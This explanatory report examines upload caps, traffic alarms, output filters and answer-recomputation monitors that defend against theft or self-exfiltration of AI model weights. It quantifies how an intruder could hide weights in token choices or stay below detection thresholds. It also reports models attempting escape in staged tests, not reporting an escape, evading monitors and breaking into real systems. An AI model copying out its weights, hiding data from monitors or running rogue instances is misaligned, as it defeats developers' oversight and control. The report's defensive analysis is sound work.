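Sophisticated insiders and states that specifically target the company are out of scope, as in 2025. The section on weight security deals with human attackers. The report assesses self-exfiltration separately, as one of eight ways a model might sabotage its developer or others.

Anthropic's models also run on cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so an upload limit on Anthropic's own systems wouldn't cover every copy. The 2025 report requires outside partners to have equivalent security. Its examples include access approvals, audit logs and penetration tests (attacks by hired experts to find weaknesses), but not upload limits. The list isn't meant to be complete, so it's unclear from these documents whether a limit applies everywhere the weights are.

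Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks was the biggest reason for changes throughout the report, including in its appendix on weight security.

All these descriptions come from Anthropic. MIRI also mentions the limits, but its source is Anthropic's announcement. Outside auditors reviewed an early design of Anthropic's 2025 security measures and suggested improvements, and the company hires penetration testers. But the 2025 report gives no results for the egress limits. A convincing check would be to give outside testers full control of an inference server, have them try to send out a dummy file as large as the weights, and publish how much got through and how long it took.

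People from other developers have contributed to work on such limits. The SL5 draft thanks OpenAI's head of security, a former head of security at Google DeepMind, and several Anthropic employees, though it notes that the people it thanks don't necessarily endorse everything in it. The acknowledgments also don't show whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind caps the data leaving its own servers.

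## Which alarms would go off before the copy was complete?

The extreme version of the cap in the Redwood Research post, which holds the weights in place for the model's whole useful life, would need no alarm. With today's traffic, a cap delays copying only by days or weeks, so someone has to notice the copying and stop it in that time:

time to notice + time to decide + time to disconnect < payload ÷ rate of copying

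The 1-trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples, compressed to 300 GB, would take at least three days to copy out under a cap of 100 GB a day. OpenAI's new procedure gives an idea of how fast an AI developer can react. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company's monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity in a training run or evaluation. Staff then have to pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In that hour, an intruder using the whole cap would get out about 4 GB, or 1.4% of the file.

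The developer also has to keep track of how much has already left. If it stops a copy at 40% and the intruder gets back in a month later, only 60% remains to be sent.

### Speed against secrecy

In their 2025 paper on verifying a model's output, Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds of copying. A fast copy finishes before anyone can intervene. A copy that takes days or weeks gives a security team time to find it, and one that takes months or years may produce a model no longer worth having. The cap is meant to rule out fast copies, and the alarms are meant to make a copy that takes weeks so risky that the intruder has to slow down.

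An intruder who sends more data each day finishes sooner but is easier to spot. The risk model from Brown's team uses a fixed daily chance of detection, which leaves out this trade-off. Suppose customers' answers total 1 TB a day and compress to 84 GB, leaving 16 GB of the 100 GB daily cap unused. An intruder who uses the whole cap would finish in three days, but customers would get no answers. An intruder who uses only the spare 16 GB would need 19 days and wouldn't delay any answers.

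This trade-off disappears if nothing limits the servers' combined traffic. In the earlier example of a copy split among 10,000 servers, each would send only 30 MB of the compressed file, which takes about a quarter of a second at 1 gigabit per second. Even an automatic alarm may be too slow, so the developer needs to cap the combined traffic before any alarm is useful.

### Alarms on traffic

The simplest alarm compares the volume of outgoing data with what is normal for that time of day. It works better on the total across all servers than on single servers. Suppose 10,000 servers each send customers 100 MB a day, and an intruder adds 1 MB to each. That adds 10 GB a day, enough to copy the compressed model in a month. If each server's traffic typically varies by 20% from day to day, nobody will notice an extra 1% on any one of them. But if the servers vary independently, the ups and downs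 mostly cancel out, so the total varies by only about 0.2% and the extra 1% stands out.

Traffic on real servers doesn't vary independently, because customers tend to be busy at the same times. Comparing outgoing with incoming data corrects for some of this. A busy day raises both figures and leaves the ratio of outgoing to incoming data about the same, while sending out stolen weights raises only the outgoing figure. The ratio can also rise for innocent reasons, such as when a developer releases a wordier model, and outsiders who send long questions can lower it.

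Rinberg and colleagues also recommend a stricter "one-in-one-out" rule, under which every outgoing message must answer an incoming request. The servers then can't start sending data on their own, so an intruder needs an outside accomplice to send requests, receive the answers and pay for them. Even if each token carried the theoretical maximum of about 17.6 bits, for a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, copying out a 1 TB model would take about 450 billion tokens and cost about $11 million at $25 per million tokens. (One commenter arrived at $1.4 million by counting a terabyte as a trillion bits instead of a trillion bytes.) Purchases on that scale would show up in the buyer's accounts, especially if the developer checks the identity of its large customers.

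An intruder whose upload crowds out customers' answers may be able to silence a server's monitoring software, but can't stop customers from complaining. A developer can also send test questions from outside and time the replies to check for delays.

Traffic alarms can catch real incidents. On 28 July 2026, monitoring at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, detected unusual data transfers during a hacking evaluation of an OpenAI model. According to OpenAI, the institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it, but that doesn't include any time the transfers were running before the alarm. The model was trying to complete the exercise, not to copy out its weights, so it may have had little reason to hide.

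### Alarms on the weight files

An intruder has to read the weights before sending them. Inference servers normally load the weights when they start and then keep them in memory, so a complete read at any other time, or by an unfamiliar program, is a good condition for a tripwire.

Anthropic's 2025 security report describes controls that make such reads easier to spot. An employee who wants access to weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. A developer that records every approval can treat any read without one as suspicious. Anthropic also uses honeypots, decoys that attract intruders. A fake weight file would make a particularly good one because no legitimate job needs to open it, so false alarms should be very rare.

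An intruder who controls an inference server can take the weights from its memory without opening any file. To catch this, the developer needs alarms on what happens next, such as unexplained computing jobs or unusual output.

### Checking whether the text is predictable

Weights sent in place of an answer look different from normal text, so a filter on outgoing messages might catch them. The crudest filter searches for suspicious patterns, such as long strings of numbers, but an intruder can easily disguise those. In July 2024, Adam Karvonen proposed a better one in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*. A small language model checks all outgoing text and flags any that it predicts poorly.

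Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict, and is roughly the number of equally likely options for each token. For chatbot conversations, Mistral-7B's average of 2.7 bits per token in the compression experiments corresponds to a perplexity of 2^2.7, or about 6.5. A filter could easily detect weights written out directly as tokens, because they would look random and have a perplexity of at least 32,000, the size of Mistral's vocabulary.

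Karvonen concludes that a developer could tolerate a very high rate of false positives from the filter. If 1 GB a day could leave unfiltered, copying GPT-4's weights, which he puts at 2 TB, would take 2,000 days. If the developer let out only 100 MB of flagged text a day, copying them through that text would take 20,000 days. At 1 TB of text a day, however, 100 MB is only 0.01% of the traffic, so the filter would have to be quite accurate or some customers would have to wait. Compressing the weights to 300 GB would also cut the 2,000 days to 300. Running the filter on stored copies would avoid slowing down answers, but it could then raise an alarm only after the text had left. Karvonen expects images and audio to be harder to filter.

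Greenblatt objected that compressing the output is strictly better than testing whether it is predictable. Predictable text compresses well, so a developer can compress it and lower the upload cap. The compressed output could still contain anything, and an intruder who controls how the server picks its words can hide data in text that looks natural. Karvonen replied that the developer can filter for predictability first and then compress. He also thought the filter would be most useful against an intruder who controls only some of the machines.

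Greenblatt is right about the limit on total data, because a filter adds nothing to a cap that already counts every bit. But unlike compression, a filter alerts the developer to attempts to steal the weights, at least when the intruder is careless or in a hurry. To detect a careful intruder, the developer has to compare each answer with what the model should have written.

### Recomputing a sample of the answers

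A model that gets the same question and the same random seed twice should write the same answer. Rinberg and colleagues use this to check whether anyone has tampered with a server's answers. A gateway records every question, answer and seed. A separate verification server picks some records at random and uses a trusted copy of the model to work out which tokens the model should have produced. If an intruder has changed some of the words to carry hidden data, those tokens won't match.

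Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it. The verification server already has the full text, so the model can process it in one pass, which is three to ten times as fast as producing it one token at a time.

Even honest answers don't match perfectly, because of the same rounding differences that can upset arithmetic coding. One common way to choose a token is to divide the range from 0 to 1 among the candidates, as an arithmetic coder does, and use the seed to pick a point in it. Suppose "on" covers 0.30 to 0.62 and "beside" covers the next stretch. A point at 0.45 gives "on" on any machine, but a point at 0.6199 might give "on" on one machine and "beside" on another, because rounding can shift the boundary slightly. The check therefore scores each token by how likely it is that rounding alone could have produced it. The experiments chose tokens differently, but the same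 idea applies.

*Defending against model weight exfiltration*, a post by the paper's authors, reports that more than 98% of tokens came out the same when recomputed, even with different chips and software. If every remaining token were a free choice between two words, an intruder could hide 1 bit in every 50 tokens, or 0.02 bits per token.

The paper's measured limit is looser. The team generated answers of up to 500 tokens to 500 prompts from real conversations. At each position, they counted how many tokens the check would have accepted. This count sets an upper limit on the hidden data, however an intruder encodes it. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, the limit was under 0.5% of what the tokens could carry in theory, or about 0.08 bits per token. The check wrongly classed 0.01% of honest tokens as "dangerous". The abstract leaves out the percent sign, which makes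 this rate look a hundred times higher. For a service that sends 1 TB of text a day, the hidden data would come to at most 5 GB a day, and copying out a 1 TB model would take over 200 days instead of one.

The 0.01% rate doesn't include tokens that fail the check but are among the model's top choices, which the check classes only as "suspicious". The researchers allowed up to 0.5% of honest tokens to fall into this category. In a later test, described in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) simulated an intruder who didn't know the seed and hid an estimated 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, more than the 0.08 in the earlier paper's limit. An alarm that responded only to dangerous tokens never went off, because all the altered tokens were classed as suspicious. The 200-day figure therefore holds only if the developer also acts on an excess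 of suspicious tokens.

The table applies these figures to the compressed 300 GB model, assuming 1 TB of text a day and a 100 GB cap on the compressed output.

| How the weights leave | Data per day | Time to copy | Most useful alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the whole cap | 100 GB | 3 days | Customers' requests fail |
| Using only the spare capacity | 16 GB | 19 days | Total volume, or ratio of outgoing to incoming data |
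| Hidden in the wording of every answer | 5 GB | 60 days | Too many suspicious tokens |
| Hidden in the 1% of answers that an accomplice receives | 50 MB | 6,000 days | Unusual customer accounts |

In the last two cases, the accomplice has to receive about 30 trillion tokens. At $25 per million, those tokens would cost $750 million, nearly ten times the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4. Rinberg and colleagues expect real intruders to do worse than their limit, because the limit assumes that the accomplice can reproduce the model's exact predictions outside the data center.

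### How many answers to check

Checking a small sample of answers is enough if the altered ones are easy to recognize. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. *Defending against model weight exfiltration* estimates that a developer would need about one verification chip for every 200,000 chips that serve customers.

An alarm's usefulness depends on how much data gets out before the developer checks the first altered answer. If the developer checks one answer in 10,000, an intruder can send about 46,000 altered answers before the chance that at least one has been checked reaches 99%. At 2 kilobytes each, that is 92 MB, or 0.03% of the compressed model. Sending the answers over a year instead of an hour doesn't help the intruder, because the amount stays the same. It does help to change each answer so little that the check can't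 tell the change from rounding noise, because the developer then needs more than one answer as evidence.

### What the check takes for granted

An intruder who controls the verification server can make it approve everything. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running it with simpler software and a separate team, or using several independent servers. The server also holds a copy of the weights, so it needs its own upload limit. That limit can be very low, because the server only has to report whether each answer passed.

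The records have to be complete and impossible to alter, or an intruder can send one answer and log another. The intruder also must not be able to predict which answers the server will check. The seeds have to come from a source that neither the intruder nor the customers control, because anyone who can choose the seed can pick among several genuine answers and hide data in that choice, even though every token matches. The method doesn't detect data hidden in the timing of messages.

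The paper acknowledges in a footnote that its check has a more basic gap when an AI is trying to copy itself. The check confirms that the server ran the model correctly. If the model itself wrote its weights into an answer, a trusted copy would do the same, and the answer would pass. A model normally can't see its own weights, so the developer has to keep weight data out of anything the model reads.

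The largest model tested had 30 billion parameters, and longer inputs of up to 12,000 tokens made the results only slightly worse. The experiments didn't include speculative decoding. Some versions of it accept any likely enough token from the small draft model, which could leave more room for hidden data. A developer could remove the rounding differences, but this would take about 60% more computing. Every mismatch would then mean tampering or a bug, but the developer would still need the records and the verification server to find it.

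### False alarms

If a check has a false-positive rate of 0.01% per token and its errors are spread evenly, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one token wrongly flagged as dangerous. A service that sends 1 TB of text a day sends about 500 million such answers. If it checked one in 10,000, about 4,800 of the 50,000 answers checked each day would set off a false alarm. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 400 hours of work a day. If there were one real theft attempt a year, reviewers would have to find it among 1.7 million false alarms.

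Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested this kind of rule on four open models. An alarm triggered by the first dangerous token went off in 98% to 100% of series of 250 honest answers. Counting every mismatch would be no better, because 41% to 87% of honest answers contained at least one.

The proposed monitor adds up weak evidence over many answers. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer, by a factor above 1 if the answer contains a mismatch that rounding rarely causes, and by 1 or slightly less if it doesn't. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. If the server is honest, the score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays fair games without borrowing. The gambler has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching $200, however long the game lasts. Adding 0.5% for the chance that the monitor misjudged the normal error rate brings the total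 risk of a false alarm to at most 1% over the monitor's entire life. An ordinary test with a 1% error rate would run that risk again each time it was repeated.

None of the honest series in the experiment set off this alarm. It caught the intruder who didn't know the seed every time, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An intruder who knew the seed was harder to catch and could sometimes stay hidden by sending less. The monitor needed a median of 85 answers to detect 0.026 hidden bits per token on one model, and almost never detected 0.046 bits per token within 250 answers on another. If an intruder could sustain that second rate in every answer of a service that sends 1 TB a day, copying the compressed 300 GB model would take about 100 days.

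The guarantee depends on conditions staying the same. The developer has to measure the normal error rate while the server is known to be uncompromised, and measure it again whenever the software or the mix of customer questions changes. An intruder whose accomplice picks unusual questions might also distort the statistics. The experiment used only 250 test answers per model, which the researchers sampled repeatedly to build the series. Keri Warr, a co-author of both papers, works at Anthropic, but neither paper says whether the company uses the method.

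### Automatic cutoff or human review

Only an automatic cutoff can stop a copy that takes seconds. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI wrote that safeguards need to "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". If the upload cap ensures that copying takes at least three days, people have time to look at the evidence before triggering a cutoff. This matters because a mistaken cutoff at the main boundary stops the service for every customer.

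A developer can let software take small steps and leave the big ones to people. Isolating one server out of 10,000 takes only 0.01% of capacity offline, so software can do it on weak evidence, even several times a day. Rinberg and colleagues suggest first slowing down the accounts or machines involved, then isolating machines and asking customers to explain unusual use. If alarms from several systems go off together, the developer should treat them as one serious incident. The service could also hold back an answer that fails the check and generate a new one.

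*ConformalGuard* (2026) applies a similar ladder of responses to phishing emails, from automatic clearance through review by an analyst or a specialist to automatic blocking. Each step has its own limit on how many legitimate emails may reach it. In a test where 2% of emails were phishing, better calibration cut false positives from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails.

The alarm could also lower the cap automatically. If the cap dropped from 100 GB a day to 10 GB, the copy would take 30 days instead of three. Many customers would have to wait for their answers, but some traffic would still get through while staff investigated.

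The developer also has to decide what happens if staff are unsure or nobody responds. Under the OpenAI procedure that Fortune describes, the run stops unless someone can show that the alarm is false. Another OpenAI monitor pauses an AI agent's session, then asks the user whether to continue. Such rules are easier to accept for a training run or a single session than for a whole commercial service, where every false alarm would cut off paying customers, giving managers a reason to make the alarm less sensitive.

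Reviewing flagged answers can also mean reading customers' private conversations. To limit this, Rinberg and colleagues suggest counting suspicious tokens under temporary pseudonyms and looking more closely only when a count gets too high.

An alarm only helps if someone acts on it. OpenAI had warning signs weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents eventually gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems. An intruder with such access may be able to turn off any alarm that administrators can change remotely, so the alarms on the main boundary need the same physical separation as the upload limit.

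## What would an AI agent inside the data center need to get its weights out?

Running on a server doesn't give an AI model control of that server. A chatbot only produces tokens, and ordinary software determines what happens to them. An agent can do more because software carries out the commands it writes, but those commands usually run on a different machine from the one that holds the weights. To copy its weights out, an agent would need several things at the same time, so a defender can stop it by reliably denying it any one of them.

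### Five conditions

| What the agent would need | What stands in the way | Effect of an upload cap |
|---|---|---|
| Read access to the weights | Access controls, encryption, separate machines for agents | None |
| Enough outgoing capacity, or control of whatever limits it | The cap itself, if the agent can't change it | Direct |
| Enough time before anyone notices and responds | Alarms and staff | The agent needs more time |
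| Somewhere outside to store and run the copy | The cost of chips, hosting companies' checks on customers | The destination has to stay online for longer |
| A way to repair the copy, if heavy compression damaged it | The cost of further training | A tighter cap favors heavier compression |

Few tasks require read access to the weights, so a developer can keep most agents on machines that can't reach the weights. Agents that work on the training and inference software are harder to isolate, and the developer has to consider every permission they could obtain as well as the ones they start with.

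Under a cap of 100 GB a day, the agent would need at least three days to upload the compressed 300 GB model from the earlier examples, and it would have to go unnoticed throughout.

Storing 300 GB is easy, but running the model takes expensive chips. NVIDIA's H200 has 141 GB of memory, so it takes at least three to hold the compressed model and eight to hold the original 1 TB. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, three come to $216 a day and eight to $576. An escaped AI would have to earn or steal the money and get past the hosting company's checks. A slow transfer makes this harder, because the receiving machine has to stay online and undiscovered until the last piece arrives.

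Heavier compression would shorten the upload, but the copy would need more training to repair. At 1.15 bits per parameter, it might need the 670 billion tokens of repair training estimated earlier. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10²⁴ in total for a model with 1 trillion parameters. A thousand H200s running at 40% of their peak speed would take nearly four months and cost about $8 million. A mixture-of-experts model would need less computation.

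The five conditions may not be independent, because an agent with administrator access might be able to read the weights, silence the alarms and change a software limit all at once. Multiplying their chances could therefore underestimate the risk. If each had a 50% chance of being met, multiplying would give only a 3% chance that all five are met, but the real chance could be higher. A limiter that nobody can adjust over the network is valuable because it wouldn't fail along with the other defenses.

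### How an AI differs from a human intruder

An AI agent may already have a login to systems that a human thief would usually have to break into. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says it widely uses Claude Opus 4.6 inside the company for research, model training, security and safeguards, both with and without a human operator.

Some defenses against hackers don't work on an agent that is already inside. Anthropic rejects operations on sensitive resources if the request comes from outside approved network locations, so a hacker elsewhere can't use a stolen password. An agent working for an employee may already send requests from an approved location. But Anthropic's physical security keys and second-person approvals may work better against an AI than against a person. An agent can't pick up a key, so it would have to deceive people or find a way around both controls.

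Anthropic expected to give Opus 4.6 no more access than a single employee has, unless it added further safeguards. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) mostly accepts this, but adds that Claude could presumably search a much larger area for weaknesses than any one employee could. METR dropped the comment from its March review of a revised version of the report. The difference in scale still matters for an upload limit, because many instances of the model could combine their separate quotas unless the cap applies to total output.

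The developer may also be using the same family of models to monitor its agents. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.5 to look for misbehavior by Claude agents, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to filter out false alarms. METR warned that a message that triggers misbehavior in one model might work on the monitors too, and recommended using several different models for important reviews. A device that only counts bytes doesn't interpret messages, so it doesn't have this weakness.

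In other ways, an AI is worse off than a human thief. It needs the developer's chips to do anything, so the developer can stop it by stopping the job. It also has to plan on machines that the developer can inspect, and its planning is often in readable text. In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) described a test called SHADE-Arena, in which a model has to complete a secret task alongside an ordinary one without getting caught. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing before acting, it couldn't avoid mentioning the secret task.

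This advantage may be shrinking. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at such secret tasks. METR's preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 and other recent models can sometimes evade monitoring when their written reasoning is turned off.

A developer can also stage many opportunities for a model to escape, which would be hard to do with an employee. In Anthropic's staged scenarios, Opus 4 never tried to copy out its weights on its own initiative. It tried only in unusual conversations that led it, over many turns, to believe that this was the ethical choice. But when a scenario began with it already running on an outside server, it was very likely to keep working toward the goal in its instructions and unlikely to report its escape. METR thinks models can recognize that such scenarios are artificial, which makes good behavior in them less reassuring.

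The records an AI leaves only help if someone checks them. In February 2026, an automated supervisor checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Anthropic's coding agent produced for more than 90% of employees. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. After further automatic filtering, a researcher read about 20 transcripts. At 10% coverage, a supervisor that picked actions at random would have a 65% chance of checking at least one suspicious action in an escape attempt that took ten of them, and a 99% chance if the attempt took 44. The real odds may be better, because the supervisor also sees what the agent did earlier in the session. METR recommended raising coverage to nearly 100%.

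These checks happen after the agent has acted, so they too depend on a cap that slows the copying down.

### How Anthropic has rated the risk

For each way a model might sabotage its developer or others, Anthropic lists the factors that reduce the risk and rates them weak, moderate or strong. The table compares the ratings for self-exfiltration in the 2025 pilot report with those for Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* from February 2026. The company-wide risk report from the same month gives identical ratings.

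| Factor that reduces the risk | Opus 4, 2025 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unlikely to try | Moderate | Moderate |
| Monitoring would probably catch an attempt | Strong | Moderate |
| A successful escape would do limited harm | Moderate | Moderate |
| Special security protects the weights | Moderate | Weak |
| The model would struggle to fund and run itself | Moderate | Weak |

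In a 2025 entry on security, Anthropic named "strict egress bandwidth limits" and a rule that two people must approve access. It thought these measures gave fairly strong assurance against agents that were less capable than human experts or knew little about its systems. Anthropic thought an Opus 4 agent with a typical technical employee's permissions was unlikely to get its own weights out, but it didn't rule this out and hadn't tested it directly.

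By February 2026, the entry on security was a single sentence that didn't mention bandwidth, and the egress limits appeared only in an appendix. Anthropic gave no reason for the lower rating in that entry, and the change doesn't show that the limits had become looser. The rating may have dropped because Opus 4.6 was more capable, and the 2025 assurance applied mainly to agents below the level of human experts.

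Most of Anthropic's confidence therefore rested on other factors. It expected that a model planning an escape would reveal this in its written reasoning, and that its attempts would fail visibly much more often than they succeeded. It also argued that catching a model trying to escape might reduce risk by more than a successful escape would raise it. That argument is weaker for more capable models, which could do more damage after escaping. Anthropic added that an escaped copy could be harmful even if the AI achieved nothing with it, because the outside server might be less secure and give human thieves another place to steal the weights from.

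Anthropic said in advance what evidence would cast doubt on its reasoning. One example was a model of similar ability copying out weights, or other data about as large and as well protected. The dummy-file test suggested earlier would produce this kind of evidence.

METR, which reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, agreed that self-exfiltration and rogue internal deployment added little catastrophic risk, and found the reasoning on both sufficient. Its review doesn't cover bandwidth limits. METR was less satisfied with the evidence on what the model could do. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five first answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR also said it would have been less confident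 in its overall conclusion if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). InfoQ (2026) reports that in the three break-ins described earlier, Anthropic's models worked in environments separate from its internal network and didn't try to copy out their own weights, so the incidents provide little evidence of how well the upload limits work.

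They are more relevant to the claim that monitoring would catch an attempt. According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that a model would have to think about a harmful plan so much that someone would catch it at least once. He objects that Anthropic noticed its models' break-ins only after events at OpenAI prompted it to go back through its records. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that this review covered more than 141,000 test runs. The August report also disclosed a case in which unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources.

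thezvi isn't convinced that Anthropic can reliably stop future models from copying themselves out. He also rejects the argument that the harm would be limited. He sees no reason to presume this for "Model 2", an internal model that he describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. His objection to relying on detection is a reason to want a physical cap, which doesn't depend on it.

### Whether a copy could survive outside

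An escaped model would still have to find computers and keep itself running. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of self-replication, success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The institute ran these tests in controlled settings, which are easier than a real data center with an upload cap and staff on watch.

An agent that succeeds at single tasks 60% of the time would still probably fail at a long plan. If an escape took four independent tasks, each with a 60% chance of success, the plan would work 13% of the time. At 5% per task, it would work about once in 160,000 attempts. But an agent that could try the 13% plan ten times without anyone noticing would have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. Developers therefore need to detect and investigate failed attempts, even those that sent out almost no data.

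A model outside its developer's data center would also have less computing power. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) introduces a self-replication test with limited resources, which is closer to that situation.

Money is another obstacle. In 2025, Anthropic noted that Opus 4 had sometimes tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up. By February 2026, Anthropic still saw a substantial chance that an escaped model would shut down because of technical errors or a lack of funds, but it now considered this a weak safeguard at best. If models keep improving, developers will have to depend more on the conditions they control: access to the weights, upload capacity and how long an agent can operate undetected.

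### Staying inside instead

The most serious objection to focusing on self-exfiltration is that an AI might do better by staying. An upload limit can't stop a rogue internal deployment, in which the model runs at full quality on the developer's own chips and needs no outside server or repair. The unauthorized instance could have its own chips or use privileged access to servers that already run the model. Anthropic assessed this separately from self-exfiltration in its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, as it had in earlier reports.

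Anthropic has rated its defenses against rogue internal deployment even lower than those against self-exfiltration. In 2025, it rated only two factors as moderate: the model's low likelihood of trying and its limited ability to succeed. It rated the rest as weak, including monitoring and the chance that staff would notice unexplained chip use. By February 2026, it no longer listed limited ability as a factor.

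METR's study of four companies found that models could start minimal deployments of this kind. The study included an exercise inside Anthropic in which, according to Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a tester spent three weeks imagining he was an evil Claude and working out how to launch a rogue deployment without getting caught.

People have already misused a powerful model without taking its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. This access lasted several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. An upload cap would not have prevented this, because the contractors only needed the model's answers.

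An AI inside the company could also do harm without running an unauthorized copy. Anthropic's February 2026 reports also cover sabotaging safety research, hiding weaknesses in code and poisoning the training data of later models. In 2025, Anthropic thought leaks of sensitive information were the most likely cause of a significant incident with Opus 4. An upload cap does little to prevent such leaks.

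Closing off one exit is still useful, mainly because the developer can shut down a rogue instance that it finds on its own chips. Anthropic points out that such an instance has to stay hidden for as long as it runs, even from safeguards the developer adds later. By contrast, an escaped model has to get past the developer's defenses only once. An escaped copy would also make theft by outsiders much more likely, which Anthropic doesn't expect from the most likely forms of rogue internal deployment.

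The two dangers can also combine, because an unmonitored instance that lasted a year could wait out a cap that delays copying by 100 days. The cap gives the developer those 100 days to find the instance and shut it down before it finishes copying out the weights.

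## What does a cap cost, and how does it compare with higher security levels?

The device that enforces an upload cap is probably the smallest part of the cap's cost. The developer also has to adjust the cap as traffic grows, pay for the computing that compresses answers, and accept some delays for customers and restrictions on staff. Neither Greenblatt nor Anthropic has published a price for any of this, so only rough estimates are possible.

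### What the developer pays for

A device that counts bytes and drops the excess needs no unusual parts, and a deliberately slow link can use decades-old technology. Upkeep is harder, because if the device takes no commands over the network, someone has to visit it to raise the cap whenever legitimate traffic outgrows it. Google's API traffic more than quadrupled in a year, and at that rate a cap with 50% headroom would be too low after three and a half months.

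Compression takes more computing than counting bytes. A model does about two calculations per parameter for each token, so Mistral-7B, the small model in the compression experiments, does about 14 billion per token. It has to run in both data centers, so 1 TB of text a day, or 500 billion tokens, takes 1.4 × 10²² calculations. About 400 H200 chips running at 40% of their peak speed could do this for $29,000 a day, at $3 per chip per hour. The real cost could easily be ten times higher, because the decoder works one token at a time and the small model also has to process the customers' questions. That would still be about 2% of the $12.5 million that 500 billion tokens would sell for at $25 per million, though many of those tokens go to people who pay nothing.

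Customers would hardly notice the delay from sending ten tokens at a time. For a model that writes 50 tokens a second, the delay is a fifth of a second, plus decoding time. Queues are a bigger problem. If demand exceeds the cap by 20% for an hour, customers at the end of that hour wait 12 minutes. A developer can avoid this by setting the cap above peak demand, but that leaves an intruder more spare capacity at quiet times.

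Some products send out too much data for a tight cap. About 2,700 one-minute videos would use up a cap of 100 GB a day. A developer with a popular video product would have to run it on separate servers with a looser cap, and the extra cost would depend on how much hardware it would otherwise share with other products.

The burden on researchers depends on what they study. RAND suggests a monthly quota of 1 GB for approved researchers, which is enough for half a million typical written answers. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, may need much more. Suppose a model has 100 layers and produces 10,000 two-byte numbers in each layer for every token. Saving them all takes 2 MB per token, so the quota runs out after 500 tokens, or about a page of text. RAND also notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability gives users full access to the weights,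 which RAND's stricter rules don't allow. For flexible work, RAND considers a room with no outside connections the most promising alternative, but it costs more and is harder to expand.

A cap can also make limits on access less burdensome. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure if more than a few dozen people have access, while others thought so strict a limit unnecessary or unrealistic. RAND thinks limited interfaces can ease this conflict considerably. Its rules allow up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights if the output is limited, but only 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network and 20 to make copies.

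### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines each level by the attackers it is likely to stop. From SL3 upward, RAND also asks for a number of "independent security layers", each of which should hold even if all the others fail.

| Level | Attackers | Limit on outgoing data | Independent layers | Security team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | None | – | Possibly one person |
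| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | None | – | On call at all hours |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies, insiders | One option for researchers' access, e.g. under 1% of the weights a year | 2 | At least 24 people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limit on all network connections, e.g. 5% of the weights a year | 4 | About 100 people or more |
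| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | For an isolated network, 50 GB a month by all routes | 8 | At least as for SL4 |

SL3 mainly guards against insiders and attackers who pose as them. The developer keeps the weights in a few central places, on machines that aren't used for less secure work. At least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and everyone with access to the weights goes through extensive screening every six months. Outside experts test the defenses using employee logins and the system's source code.

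At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. The weights sit in physically separate setups, which RAND suspects standard cloud services can't provide. Outside connections pass through specialized hardware that can't run arbitrary code. The developer also uses confidential computing, which protects data inside a sealed part of the chip during processing. The security team can veto product decisions.

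SL5 adds armed guards and forbids anyone to work on the system alone. The weights stay either on a completely isolated network or inside sealed devices that can run and fine-tune the model but can't output its weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. It concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community.

### How tight RAND's caps are

RAND's example cap for SL4 is far too strict for a popular chatbot. It allows 5% of the model's size a year, which for a 1 TB model is 50 GB, or 137 MB a day. OpenAI's estimated 1 TB of daily text would still be about 84 GB after compression, about 600 times the daily limit.

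RAND allows a developer to have many protected setups, each as small as a single device. If 10,000 servers each had an allowance of 137 MB a day, together they could send 1.4 TB a day, enough for all the answers even without compression. But an intruder who had broken into every server could then copy out the model in about 18 hours. The SL4 cap is therefore strict only if the developer counts the servers together or can rule out a break-in that spreads to many of them. RAND says setting the threshold accurately will take more research.

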